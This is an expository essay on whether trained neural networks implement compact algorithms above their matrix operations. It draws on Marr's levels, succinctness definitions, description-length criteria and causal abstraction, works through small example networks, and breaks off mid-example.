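# Whether trained neural networks have algorithmic explanations above their matrix operations

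## Networks, levels of explanation and the question

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values. A computer sets those values from examples, and the finished function then turns inputs into outputs, such as a photograph into a label or a stretch of text into a guess at the next word. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are networks of this kind, and the biggest contain hundreds of billions of values. Anyone with a copy of a network can read every value and repeat every step of its arithmetic. Researchers disagree about whether the arithmetic also carries out an algorithm, a procedure that someone could state far more briefly, or is itself the shortest account of what the network does.

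### Layers, weights and activations

The basic part of a network is the unit. A unit multiplies each input by a number, the weight for that input, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. *NN Review* (Whitney, 2025), a set of lecture slides based on Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing, gives the example of a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. The inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 give a sum of 0.87, and the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, turns 0.87 into 0.70. A more common nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

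A layer is a group of units that share the same inputs x. If the units' weights form the rows of a matrix W and their biases form a list b, the layer computes f(Wx + b), which is one matrix multiplication, one addition and the nonlinear function f. Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so the lecture *Neural Networks* (2026) describes the entire computation as a composition of functions. The nonlinear function makes stacking layers worthwhile, because two matrix multiplications with nothing between them equal a single one. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, adds an operation called attention, which moves information between positions in a text. Attention also consists of matrix multiplications and a simple nonlinear function.

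A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. During the pass, the units produce numbers called activations, which change with every input while the weights stay fixed. The weights, the multiplications and the nonlinear functions together form the network's substrate. The physics of the chips is a level below the substrate, and it can differ from one machine to the next while the network computes the same function.

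*Feedforward Neural Networks*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, contains a network small enough to take in whole. It has three inputs, x, y and z, each either 0 (false) or 1 (true), and two layers:

- h₁ = ReLU(x + y − 1)
- h₂ = ReLU(−x + z)
- output = sigmoid(−5 + 10h₁ + 10h₂)

When x = 1, y = 0 and z = 1, h₁ and h₂ are both 0, the final sum is −5, and the sigmoid of −5 is about 0.007, which is effectively false. Across all eight possible inputs, the output is near 1 when x and y are both true or when x is false and z is true, and near 0 otherwise. This is the rule "if x, then y; otherwise z". So this network has two descriptions, its arithmetic and this short rule, and the rule is accurate to within about 0.7 per cent.

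Poole and Mackworth began with a logical formula and chose weights to fit it, whereas nobody begins with a rule when training a network.

### How training sets the weights

*Feedforward Deep Networks*, a draft chapter of Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook on deep learning, describes training as choosing parameters (the weights and biases) based on examples that each pair an input with the desired output. A loss function measures, as a single number, how far the network's output is from the desired one. Training usually uses gradient descent, in which the computer works out whether a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over a very large number of examples.

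People still choose the number and size of the layers, the loss function and the data, but they do not decide how the network does the task. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a later version of the textbook chapter, describes this as an advantage, because the designer only has to find the right general family of functions and can leave the exact function to training.

Researchers have a trained network's weights and architecture. They can compute the output for any input, repeat any experiment exactly, and stop a forward pass halfway to change any number. They still cannot say how a large network does most of what it does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare their position with that of a biologist who knows the precise reactions in every cell. (Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to reverse-engineer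 the internal computation of trained networks.) The numbers are unlabelled, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the variables that matter are generally neither single units nor single weights, so investigators have to posit them and then test for them, much as physicists did with subatomic particles. Having built the network does not remove the difficulty. The International AI Safety Report 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly, describes the behaviour of general-purpose models as often hard to predict "even for developers".

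### Marr's three levels

People who ask "how does it work?" can want several things. The standard way to separate them comes from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision. In *The Philosophy and the approach*, the opening chapter of a book on vision, Marr (1982) holds that fully understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels, which he explains with a supermarket cash register.

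The top level is what the device computes and why. The cash register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers and shopkeepers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't change the total, paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. Marr points out that these conditions are enough to define addition mathematically.

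The middle level consists of the representation and the algorithm. The register might hold prices as Arabic numerals, add the rightmost digits first and carry when a sum exceeds nine. It might instead use binary numerals, which would change the steps. The bottom level is the physical form, which could be cogwheels or transistors. A child who adds on paper from right to left may be implementing the same algorithm as the transistors.

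He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) apply the scheme to language models with a grammatical example. The claim that a model can complete sentences grammatically is about the top level. A middle-level claim would be that the model first locates the subject of the sentence, then works out whether the subject is singular or plural, then picks the verb form to match. The claim that a particular set of neurons encodes the subject's number is about the bottom level. For neural networks, Ayonrinde and Jaburi place the matrix multiplications at the bottom level, along with the hardware that runs them, and observe that researchers know essentially everything about this level formally. The top level is known at least in outline, since somebody chose the task. The middle, algorithmic level remains to be explained, although Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural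 Networks*, deny that there is any mystery about systems that people designed and built.

The middle level matters in practice because, as Marr remarks, different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways when pushed to their limits. Two traditional chess programs may both play well, but one that searches three moves ahead will miss a trap four moves deep, while one that relies on stored positions will fail as soon as the game reaches a position it has not stored. An opponent who knows only that both programs play chess, or who has only a list of the processor's operations, would struggle to exploit either weakness.

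Marr's levels are levels of analysis, meaning different questions about the same mechanism. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, warn against picturing the algorithm as a larger part sitting on top of smaller parts. A network with an algorithm "above" its matrix operations would contain only those operations, and the algorithm would be a second true description of them.

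Marr's three levels may not suit networks at all. Pillow (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful*, grants that they make sense for digital computers, since a programmer can pose the problem of sorting a list, choose between quicksort and bubble sort, and think about hardware separately. Pillow finds the separation much less obvious for brains, and quotes the neuroscientist Tony Movshon's remark that anyone who believes "the connection is the computation" must think Marr is wrong. Artificial networks fall between the two cases. They run on digital computers, but no programmer picked an algorithm before the weights existed, and a network's architecture and learning rule often strongly constrain what it can compute. Pillow also lists rival schemes with two, four and seven levels. These are reasons not to insist on exactly three levels or expect them to separate cleanly, but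 they don't settle whether a given set of weights carries out a procedure that quite different weights could also carry out.

### The explanation that always exists

If a network f gives the output y for an input x, we can always explain this by writing down the whole forward pass, including every multiplication, sum and application of the nonlinear function. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this trace the "straightforward explanation" and note that it is a formal proof that f(x) = y. Anyone can check each line, no step between input and output is missing, and the network really computes every intermediate number. An explanation of the small network's answer to x = 1, y = 0, z = 1 took three such steps.

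A trace is still an unsatisfying explanation, and only partly because of its length. If a forward pass uses a hundred billion weights, its trace contains at least a hundred billion multiplications, which no person could read. But the small network's three-step trace is incomplete even though it is short. It covers only one input and does not show that changing z would have made no difference. The rule "if x, then y; otherwise z" shows this and also covers the other seven inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations in terms of the features or concepts that a network has learned, and a trace contains none.

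Marr made a similar complaint about the artificial intelligence of the 1970s. In *Understanding Complex Information-Processing Systems*, a section of the same chapter, he objects that researchers accepted a program for a task as a theory of the task, and that often the only way to learn whether a program could handle a particular case was to run it. Bechtel and Shagrir describe what science would be like if this were always the case. They use "design principles" to mean patterns of organisation that produce the same result across many different implementations. Without such principles, an investigator asked why a system behaved as it did could only point to a simulation of the whole system.

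Marr illustrates higher-level description with a bottle of gas. Physicists describe the gas by its temperature, pressure and density rather than by an equation for every particle, though they expect the two descriptions to agree in principle. The comparison shows what a higher-level description would do for a network, but it isn't evidence that networks have one. Gas particles are alike, and averaging over them loses almost nothing that matters at the scale of the bottle. We cannot assume in advance that the same is true of a network's weights.

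### The question and its four claims

The question is whether a trained network has a true and compact description as an algorithm, or whether the arithmetic is the shortest account there is. Some hold that what networks learn is incompressible, in which case no full explanation would be shorter than the weights. The blog post *do we understand how neural networks* describes gradient descent as a search that returns solutions too complicated for their makers to read, and says it is unclear whether there is always something there to understand.

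A true algorithmic explanation of a network has to match more than its outputs, because two programs can sort the same lists by different steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that is faithful to a network's behaviour from one whose intermediate stages also match the network's own. Only the second kind describes the network's algorithm, rather than just an algorithm for the same task.

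A description is "compact" if it is much shorter than the list of weights and still reproduces what it describes to a stated accuracy. The accuracy has to be part of the claim, because even the rule for the small network is off by 0.7 per cent, and a description that is short at one tolerance may have to be much longer at a stricter one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one never interprets a network as such, only "at a given scale of precision".

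The question also runs together four claims, and each can fail while the ones before it hold.

1. **An algorithmic description exists.** The forward pass is already a list of steps, so this says something only if it means a description above the substrate.
2. **It is compact.** A network that has memorised random labels may follow the procedure "look up the input and return its label", but the procedure has to include the whole list of labels.
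3. **Someone can find it.** The output of a good cipher has a short description, namely the program and its key, which in practice nobody without the key can recover.
4. **People can understand it.** A short program could rest on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call "alien concepts", ones that a network's computation depends on and that resist translation into human terms.

Writers on the subject often assert several of these at once. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture a Principle of Explanatory Optimism, whose strong form holds that humans can understand everything important in the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems. They expect such explanations to be relatively short, with a length that grows more slowly than the number of parameters and does not depend on the number of input examples. This commits them to the claims that explanations exist, are compact and can be understood by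 humans. They are more guarded about finding the explanations. The search may take a lot of computation, and they expect arguments for the conjecture to resemble proofs that an explanation exists more than methods for producing one. They do not argue that the conjecture is true, but they consider its weaker form, which covers most important behaviour instead of all of it, essential to their field.

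## What counts as an algorithm above the matrix operations

The claim that a network carries out an algorithm has no definite meaning until someone defines "algorithm". If any list of steps counts, every network has an algorithm, because its forward pass is one. If an algorithm has to be something a programmer might have written, a network could be ruled out merely because its method is unfamiliar.

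### Functions, programs and algorithms

A mathematical function pairs inputs with outputs without specifying how to compute the outputs. A program is a set of instructions for a particular kind of machine. An algorithm is more specific than a function but less specific than a program. It specifies the steps, but programs in many languages and on many machines can carry them out.

Very different procedures can compute the same function. The small network's rule, "if x, then y; otherwise z", computes the same function as a table with eight rows, and at that size neither has much advantage over the other. The difference is much larger when the task is to decide whether a string of 30 binary digits contains an odd number of 1s. A table of answers needs 2³⁰ rows, over a billion. The alternative is to read the digits one at a time, starting with a note that reads "even" and switching it between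 "even" and "odd" at every 1. This procedure takes one sentence to state and also works for 31 digits, for which the table has no rows. Someone who saw only the answers for 30-digit strings couldn't tell which procedure had produced them.

Procedures can also differ by much less. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, compares two versions of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor. Given 48 and 18, one version subtracts 18 repeatedly until the result is smaller than 18, going from 48 to 30 to 12. It does the same with 18 and 12, which leaves 6, and then with 12 and 6, which leaves 0, so the answer is 6. The other version replaces the repeated subtraction with a single instruction, "take the remainder", and goes straight from 48 and 18 to 12.

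Seiller treats the subtraction version as a more specific version of the remainder version, rather than as the same algorithm or an entirely separate one. Any program that carries out the subtraction version also carries out the remainder version, since repeated subtraction is one way of taking a remainder. The reverse isn't true, because a program could find the remainder by long division and never hold the number 30. So one program implements many algorithms, some more specific than others. If the same is true of networks, "which algorithm does it run?" may have several correct answers at different levels of detail, and two researchers could give different answers without disagreeing.

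### Seiller's definitions

Seiller makes this exact by starting with programs. A model of computation consists of the states a machine can be in and the primitive instructions that turn one state into another. For a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, the states are the possible contents of a tape, and the instructions move along the tape, read a symbol or write one. A program is a kind of flow chart, a graph with a marked start and finish whose arrows each carry one primitive instruction.

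On this account, an algorithm is a finite graph of the same kind, but its arrows carry operations on abstract data instead of machine instructions. "Abstract data" means a set of values and the operations allowed on them, such as the whole numbers with a test for zero and an operation that adds one. The definition leaves out how a machine might store a number. The graph fixes the order of the steps, and the data structure determines what each step means. Seiller also lets axioms define the data structure, so Euclid's method counts as one algorithm whether someone applies it to whole numbers or to polynomials.

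To implement an algorithm, a programmer replaces every arrow with a small program that performs its operation and joins these programs end to end. A program implements the algorithm if it can be assembled this way and its pieces respect a chosen way of representing the data. If Δ(d) is the machine's representation of a value d, the piece for an operation f must turn Δ(d) into Δ(f(d)). For example, to add one to 5, a machine that stores numbers as tally marks has to turn 11111 into 111111, while one that uses binary has to turn 101 into 110. The two pieces of program differ but perform the same operation. A network doesn't come with a rule for reading values off its activations, so anyone who claims that it implements an algorithm has to supply one, and whether the claim holds depends heavily on which rules are allowed.

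### Why a list of matrices is not enough

Seiller objects that the definition would already make every network an algorithm, leaving nothing to discover. If the data are lists of numbers and the allowed operations include multiplication by each of the network's own weight matrices, then the network is a graph with an arrow for every operation, and running the network implements that graph.

Seiller accepts that this reading is coherent, and that it fits the recent habit of calling any machine learning system "an algorithm". But it clashes with the older idea in mathematics and computer science that an algorithm is also a description people can follow and pass on. Seiller therefore keeps the definition and adds a condition on length. First fix a function f that grows more slowly than n, in the sense that f(n)/n shrinks towards zero. A program P admits an "f-succinct" algorithm if P implements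 some algorithm A for which

size(A) ≤ f(size(P)).

If f is the square root, a program of size one million needs an algorithm of size at most 1,000, and a program of size one hundred billion needs one of size at most about 316,000. The rule "half the length of the program" is not a permissible f, because n/2 never shrinks relative to n. Seiller leaves the choice of f open, and the choice matters. For any single network, someone could pick an f so generous at that particular size that almost anything passes. The condition has force only if people agree on f beforehand, or if they apply it to a series of ever larger networks. (Seiller also argues that most large programs have no succinct algorithm, but trained networks may not be typical programs.)

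The definition also has a loophole at the opposite end. A graph with one arrow labelled "predict the next word" is as small as a graph can be, and a language model implements it because the definition places no limit on the allowed operations. To close the loophole, the size of an algorithm has to include the length of a full description of its operations. Seiller's comparison with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, is stricter because it relies on a fixed procedure that turns A back into P. No fixed procedure could recover a model's weights from the words "predict the next word". But this requirement may be too strict, since a description of what a network does can be short even if a description of its exact weights cannot. The small network, for example, would still follow its rule if one of its weights were 10.01 instead of 10, so the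 rule doesn't determine that weight.

An interesting algorithmic description has to lie between two trivial ones: a single step that names the task and a complete list of the matrices. It should have few steps, each with a short definition.

### Whether anything remains to explain

In 2023 Matt Welsh wrote that "nobody actually understands how large AI models work". A response in Communications of the ACM asked what it would mean to understand them. Its author objected that research on explaining networks extracts separate features and treats them as propositions, which seems to assume what it should prove.

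Guest and colleagues reject the complaint. They argue that people know the structure of networks "because we designed and built them", know what the networks are for, and know the mathematical function that each network should approximate. In their view, people do not understand the data that training has stored in the weights. They add that unpredictable behaviour is not unique to networks. Pendulums and databases also behave in ways that nobody can predict or control, yet experts understand them.

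A surprising answer from a chatbot is not evidence of an undiscovered algorithm, because systems that follow simple rules can also be hard to predict. A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from another, obeys short equations, yet tiny differences in its starting position soon make its path unpredictable. No hidden mechanism is needed to explain this.

Their other points show less than they seem to. People designed the architecture and the training procedure, but Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) reports that researchers have no idea how to choose good values for the weights in advance, so they start with random ones. A network also doesn't necessarily compute the function it is supposed to approximate. Training examples specify the desired output only for the inputs they contain, and two networks that agree on all of those inputs can differ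 on every other input.

Someone can know what function a program computes and have its complete code without knowing its algorithm. A person who has the machine code of a program and knows that it finds greatest common divisors still has to work out whether it repeatedly subtracts or takes remainders. The method affects how many steps the program needs. For the numbers 1,000,000 and 1, the subtraction method takes a million steps, while the remainder method takes one.

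Guest and colleagues reply to this with an analogy to logistic regression, an old statistical method for estimating probabilities. Its arithmetic is the same as that of a single unit with a sigmoid function. They ask what changes when there are thousands of units, if people understand one.

Suppose a single unit could compute "if x, then y; otherwise z", using weights a, b and c for the inputs x, y and z and a bias d. Its sum would have to be positive whenever the rule gives "true" and negative whenever it gives "false".

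- The rule is true for (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The unit's sums are a + b + d and c + d, which together make a + b + c + 2d.
- The rule is false for (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). The sums are a + c + d and b + d, which also make a + b + c + 2d.

No single unit can compute the rule, whatever its weights, because the same total would have to be both positive and negative, but three units together can. Their joint behaviour depends on how the weights fit together, and someone could understand each unit perfectly without noticing the rule. Similarly, someone could fully understand one transistor and still know nothing about which program the computer is running.

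The analogy is also weak because large logistic regressions are not always transparent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that even simple linear models can be hard to interpret when they have very many inputs, especially if the inputs are strongly correlated. Knowing how the units work therefore can't settle whether large networks contain interesting algorithms, though none of this proves that they do.

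If a network stores its training data in compressed form, the data is not the only unknown. The network also has some scheme for compressing and recovering the data, which is an algorithm in the ordinary sense. That scheme also determines what the network does with inputs that were not in the data. For example, someone could store the roughly 5,200 Sundays in a century as a list of dates, or as one date and the instruction to keep adding seven days. Both give the same dates for that century, but only the instruction also gives the correct Sundays for the next one.

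Part of the dispute is over the word "understand", which Guest and colleagues complain is not a technical term in these debates, though philosophers of science do have technical versions of it. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) separates functional understanding, which covers what a thing is supposed to do but not how, from explanatory understanding, which on stricter readings requires an account of how it actually works. People have functional understanding of a language model, and they know its arithmetic completely. Whether they lack explanatory understanding depends on whether the arithmetic already counts as the "how". If the network also follows a shorter procedure that nobody has identified, then part of how it works is unknown, however we define "understand".

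### Matching the outputs and matching the steps

Both versions of Euclid's method give identical answers, so only the steps can show which one a program uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a match in outputs behavioural faithfulness and a match in steps explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is explanatorily faithful, for a given range of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer match the network's activations there. If a network represented 30 while computing 6 from 48 and 18, this would favour the subtraction version. The match can be good for small numbers and poor for large ones.

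To represent a property, such as a number, activations must do more than vary with it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from Jacqueline Harding. The activations must carry information about the property. The network must use that information, so that its performance drops if someone removes it. And it must be possible to mislead the network by inserting activations that carry the wrong information.

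*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) points out a weakness in comparing layer by layer. The number of layers is a design choice, a computation can often be flattened into fewer layers, and researchers have found mechanisms that run across several. The paper favors dividing a network by what its parts do.

Explanatory faithfulness also assumes that a network has steps of its own beyond the trace of its arithmetic. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "ur-explanation" for the ideal account of these steps in terms of the structures the network has learned. They defend the idea by adapting the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that scientific theories predict new observations so well that it would be a miracle if they weren't at least roughly true. Networks also predict well on unseen data, they argue, so their internal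 structures probably correspond to real structures in the world. Ayonrinde and Jaburi then apply the argument to explanations of networks. If an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer and still holds when researchers intervene on the network, it is probably close to the ur-explanation.

This is a fair reason to think that networks which generalise have picked up real regularities, but a much weaker reason for their further conclusion that each network's ur-explanation is unique. Different procedures can succeed at the same task, as the two versions of Euclid's method show. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a real case in which two teams studied the same algorithmic task and produced apparently valid explanations of the same model that contradict each other. Two explanations can both be correct if one is a more detailed version of the other,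 but these two are inconsistent, so at least one must be wrong.

### The case for explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is in effect an assumption that alien concepts rarely or never matter to what a network does. A concept that people lack isn't alien if a good explanation could teach it to them.

They think a convincing case against the principle should make researchers consider other work, because their field depends on it. To make the principle plausible, they borrow an analogy from the physicist David Deutsch. Any universal computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, so perhaps any mind above a certain threshold can understand any other such mind, given enough time, notes and good explanations.

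They also discuss the possibility that systems learning about the same world arrive at the same concepts. Networks that learned to recognise cars, for example, developed detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies without anyone telling them to. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge evidence that people and machines don't always share concepts, so they base the principle on the weaker idea that people could learn the machine's concepts even where they don't yet have them.

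The field's need for the principle is not evidence that the principle is true. The analogy with computers has a gap, because simulating something is not the same as understanding it. A person with enough time and paper could carry out a whole forward pass by hand and end up with only a record of the calculations. Defining the class of minds to which the principle applies is also left to future work. Until that class is defined, anyone can dismiss a counterexample as belonging to a different class.

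### Choosing the shortest faithful explanation

Gauderis and colleagues want a way to choose between explanations that doesn't depend on anyone's taste, or depends on it as little as possible. They start from the principle of minimum description length. To compare theories of some data, one adds the number of bits needed to state each theory to the number needed to correct its errors, and picks the theory with the lowest total. In this case the "data" is what the network computes, and the "theory" is an explanation of it:

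total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections.

Trading an explanation's error against its complexity makes sense for ordinary scientific data, which is noisy. Because researchers can inspect a network's function exactly, Gauderis and colleagues instead set a limit on the error and look for the least complex explanation within it.

The limit applies to every part of the network that the explanation covers. A reader must be able to reconstruct what each part does, to within the tolerance, from the explanation of that part. This excludes descriptions such as "a mathematical function", which is true of any component, and the one-arrow graph labelled "predict the next word", because neither gives enough detail for the reconstruction.

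Their worked example is a tiny classifier that takes 64 input features and scores two animals and two colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 bits for each component or connection in the diagram.

| Description of the classifier | Weights | Diagram elements | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large matrix | 256 | 3 | 2,096 |
| Three matrices, with animal and colour entangled | 208 | 10 | 1,824 |
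| Three matrices, with animal and colour separate | 200 | 9 | 1,744 |

The last description is the shortest and also the most informative, because it shows that the classifier computes colour without using the part that identifies animals. But it is only 17 per cent shorter than the single-matrix description, and 1,600 of its 1,744 bits still encode weights. The example shows how a shorter description can expose structure, and Gauderis and colleagues offer it only as an illustration of the method. It falls far short of replacing the matrices with an algorithm in Seiller's succinct sense.

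The bits in the table measure what they call representation complexity, which depends on the model and the chosen code. They also define interpretation complexity, the difficulty of connecting the parts to ideas a person already has. A new description is an improvement only if it reduces representation complexity by at least as much as it increases interpretation complexity. Separating animal from colour saves 80 bits, and they judge that it makes nothing harder to interpret. In other cases the shorter description might have less familiar parts.

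Nobody knows how to measure interpretation complexity directly, so Gauderis and colleagues suggest building a guess about it into the code, which would give short descriptions to forms that people tend to find easy, such as sparse connections and hierarchies. If the guess is right, compression favours explanations that people can follow. The guess is a version of explanatory optimism, but their theorems do not assume it. They say that if a network's parts have no simpler interpretation, the absence of a successful compression will reveal this, though in practice a poor search can also fail to find one that exists.

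The interpreter must still choose how much error to tolerate, how to measure it, which inputs to test, which code to use, and what "simple" means. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish counting the entities an explanation mentions, counting the bits needed to write it down, and finding the shortest program that generates it. They note that these measures may rank the same explanations differently. The interpreter's choices affect which explanation is best, but they don't make all explanations equally good. Once two researchers agree on these choices, they can check whether a proposed explanation stays within the error limit and count its bits.

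## Implementing an algorithm: the causal abstraction account

To show that a network implements an algorithm, an investigator needs both a rule for reading the algorithm's values off the activations and evidence that the network uses those values. Under the theory of causal abstraction, the investigator tests this by changing a value inside the network, making the corresponding change in the algorithm, and checking whether the results still agree.

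### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a mechanism for each variable, which is a function that computes its value from the values of other variables. Running the model means starting with the inputs and applying the mechanisms in order. A network is a causal model in which every unit is a variable, and a unit's weights, bias and nonlinear function make up its mechanism. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, also treat algorithms as causal models, so the same terms can describe both the network and the algorithm it might implement.

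Their main example of an algorithm is a circuit with four inputs, each 0 or 1, and three XNOR gates. An XNOR gate outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ.

- B₁ = XNOR(A₁, A₂)
- B₂ = XNOR(A₃, A₄)
- C = XNOR(B₁, B₂)

B₁ records whether the first pair matches, and B₂ whether the second does. C is 1 if both pairs match or neither does. Psychologists call this task hierarchical equality and use it to test whether animals and young children can recognise a relation between relations.

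An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant and leaves the others unchanged. On the input (1, 0, 1, 1), B₁ is 0, B₂ is 1 and C is 0. Holding B₂ at 0 changes C to 1, even though the third and fourth inputs still match. Interventions can therefore distinguish algorithms that give the same output for every input through different intermediate values.

### Exact transformation and constructive abstraction

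Suppose L is a detailed model and H a simpler one. A function τ translates states of L into states of H, and a function ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, introduced the idea of an exact transformation. They stated it for probability distributions, but a network gives the same result every time, so a simpler form is enough. H is an exact transformation of L if, for every permitted intervention i,

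τ(result of running L under i) = result of running H under ω(i).

On the left, we intervene on the detailed model, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention, apply it to the simple model and run that. The two results must be the same.

Rubenstein and colleagues use total cholesterol to illustrate how a high-level variable can fail. Raising it increased heart disease in some trials and reduced it in others. The total is the sum of LDL and HDL, and the current consensus is that LDL raises the risk of heart disease and HDL lowers it. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects, so no causal model that uses only the total can be right about both. A variable proposed for a network can fail in the same way if it lumps together activations that have different effects on later layers.

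Beckers and Halpern (2018) objected in *Abstracting Causal Models* that exact transformation is too permissive. If the only permitted intervention is to do nothing, and only one starting condition can occur, two unrelated models are exact transformations of each other. Each has a single possible outcome, and τ can map one outcome to the other. Beckers and Halpern therefore require τ to reach every state of H, and they let τ determine which interventions correspond, so that nobody can choose ω separately to hide a mismatch.

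Their strictest version, constructive abstraction, also requires τ to compute each variable in H from its own group of variables in L. The groups do not overlap, and τ may ignore leftover variables. In one of their examples, 99 voters form three groups of 33, and the simple model contains only each group's total. Fixing every vote in a group corresponds to fixing its total, but fixing one person's vote has no counterpart in the simple model. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes constructive abstraction as perhaps the paradigmatic kind and particularly useful for AI models.

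In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) show that every grouping of this kind combines three operations: ignoring some variables, merging others into groups, and merging values whose differences don't matter.

### A network that implements the circuit

Geiger, Harding and Icard construct a network by hand that implements the three-gate circuit. It has thirteen variables: four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. If a = |x₁ − x₂| and b = |x₃ − x₄|, the layers compute:

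- First hidden layer: ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₃ − x₄), ReLU(x₄ − x₃)
- Second hidden layer: ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a, b
- Output: y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

At most one of the first two units can be positive, so their sum is a. The other two units in that layer add up to b in the same way. The final weights are 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99. The last two must be negative because with +0.99, two mismatched pairs would give an output of 1.98 instead of 0. The larger version of the example in *Causal Abstraction* uses −(1 − ε) for these weights, where ε is a small number.

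The translation from the network to the circuit sets B₁ to 1 if the first two hidden units are equal and to 0 otherwise. It sets B₂ the same way, using the third and fourth units. It sets C to 1, meaning "alike", if y is 0, and to 0 if y is positive. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the circuit.

An interchange intervention runs the network on a base input but gives some of its units the values they have on another input, the source. The last row of this table shows the effect of taking the values of the third and fourth hidden units from the source.

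| Run | First hidden layer | a | b | y | B₁ | B₂ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input (1, 0, 1, 1) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Source input (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Base with two units from the source | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each input alone gives "not alike", but the combination gives "alike". The circuit predicts this, because replacing B₂ in the base run with its source value makes B₁ and B₂ equal. When the inputs are 0 or 1, a and b are also 0 or 1, and they remain so after an interchange intervention on B₁ or B₂. The output y is 0 when a = b and 0.01 when they differ, so the network and the circuit agree in every case.

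The agreement covers only states that some input produces. Setting the first two hidden units to 0.5 each would make them equal, which the translation maps to a match. But their sum would be 1, so the later layers would respond as they do to a mismatch. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues exclude such cases by leaving the translation undefined for hidden values that no input produces. A claim that a network implements an algorithm is therefore about a particular set of inputs.

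### Approximate abstraction

Suppose the inputs can be any numbers and each of the first two gates tests whether the numbers in its pair are equal. On the input (1, 0, 0.004, 0), neither pair matches, so the circuit outputs "alike". In the network, a = 1 and b = 0.004, so |a − b| is 0.996 and 0.99(a + b) is about 0.994. The network outputs the difference, about 0.002, which is positive and means "not alike". The circuit and the network disagree in this way whenever both pairs differ but one difference is more than 199 times the other, so the circuit only approximates the network when any numbers are allowed as inputs.

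Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, think this is the usual situation in science. The ideal gas law, for example, is inaccurate for real gases but extremely useful for understanding and manipulating them. An approximate abstraction measures how far apart the two routes end, rather than requiring them to end in the same place. In Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues' general definition, the investigator chooses a measure of distance between states, a probability for each intervention, and a way to summarise the results. The summary might be the average distance, whereas Beckers and colleagues use the largest.

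These choices can matter a great deal. If the four inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, the hand-built network and the circuit agree about 99.3 per cent of the time. But two random numbers are almost never equal, so the circuit's output is almost always "alike", and a program that always printed "alike" would match the network equally often. A worst-case measure would fail the circuit because of inputs like (1, 0, 0.004, 0). If every input is either 0 or 1, the circuit is perfect by either measure.

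A short rule also describes the network exactly for all inputs: the output is "alike" unless one difference is more than 199 times the other. This rule and the circuit always give the same answers when the inputs are limited to 0 and 1, so only a wider range of inputs shows which describes the network better.

Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a similar choice between a simple algorithm that a network follows almost perfectly and a more complicated one that also reproduces the network's mistakes. Strictly speaking, the network implements the complicated one. They suggest that the simple one may still explain more, for example if the larger system treats the deviations as errors and tends to correct them.

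### Translations and the linear representation hypothesis

In the hand-built network, each of the circuit's variables has its own units, which is rare in trained networks. Work in the 1980s showed that training tends to spread each concept over many units and to make each unit help represent several concepts. The algorithm's variables then can't be matched to non-overlapping groups of units, but the activations may still contain them in another form.

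The remedy is to translate the activations into new variables before grouping them. The translation must be reversible so that it loses no information. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore define a system as implementing an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some permitted translation of the system. The function that performs the translation is often called an alignment map.

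Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example. A network takes two inputs, p and q, each 0 or 1, and computes "p and q". It has two hidden units:

- h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q
- h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

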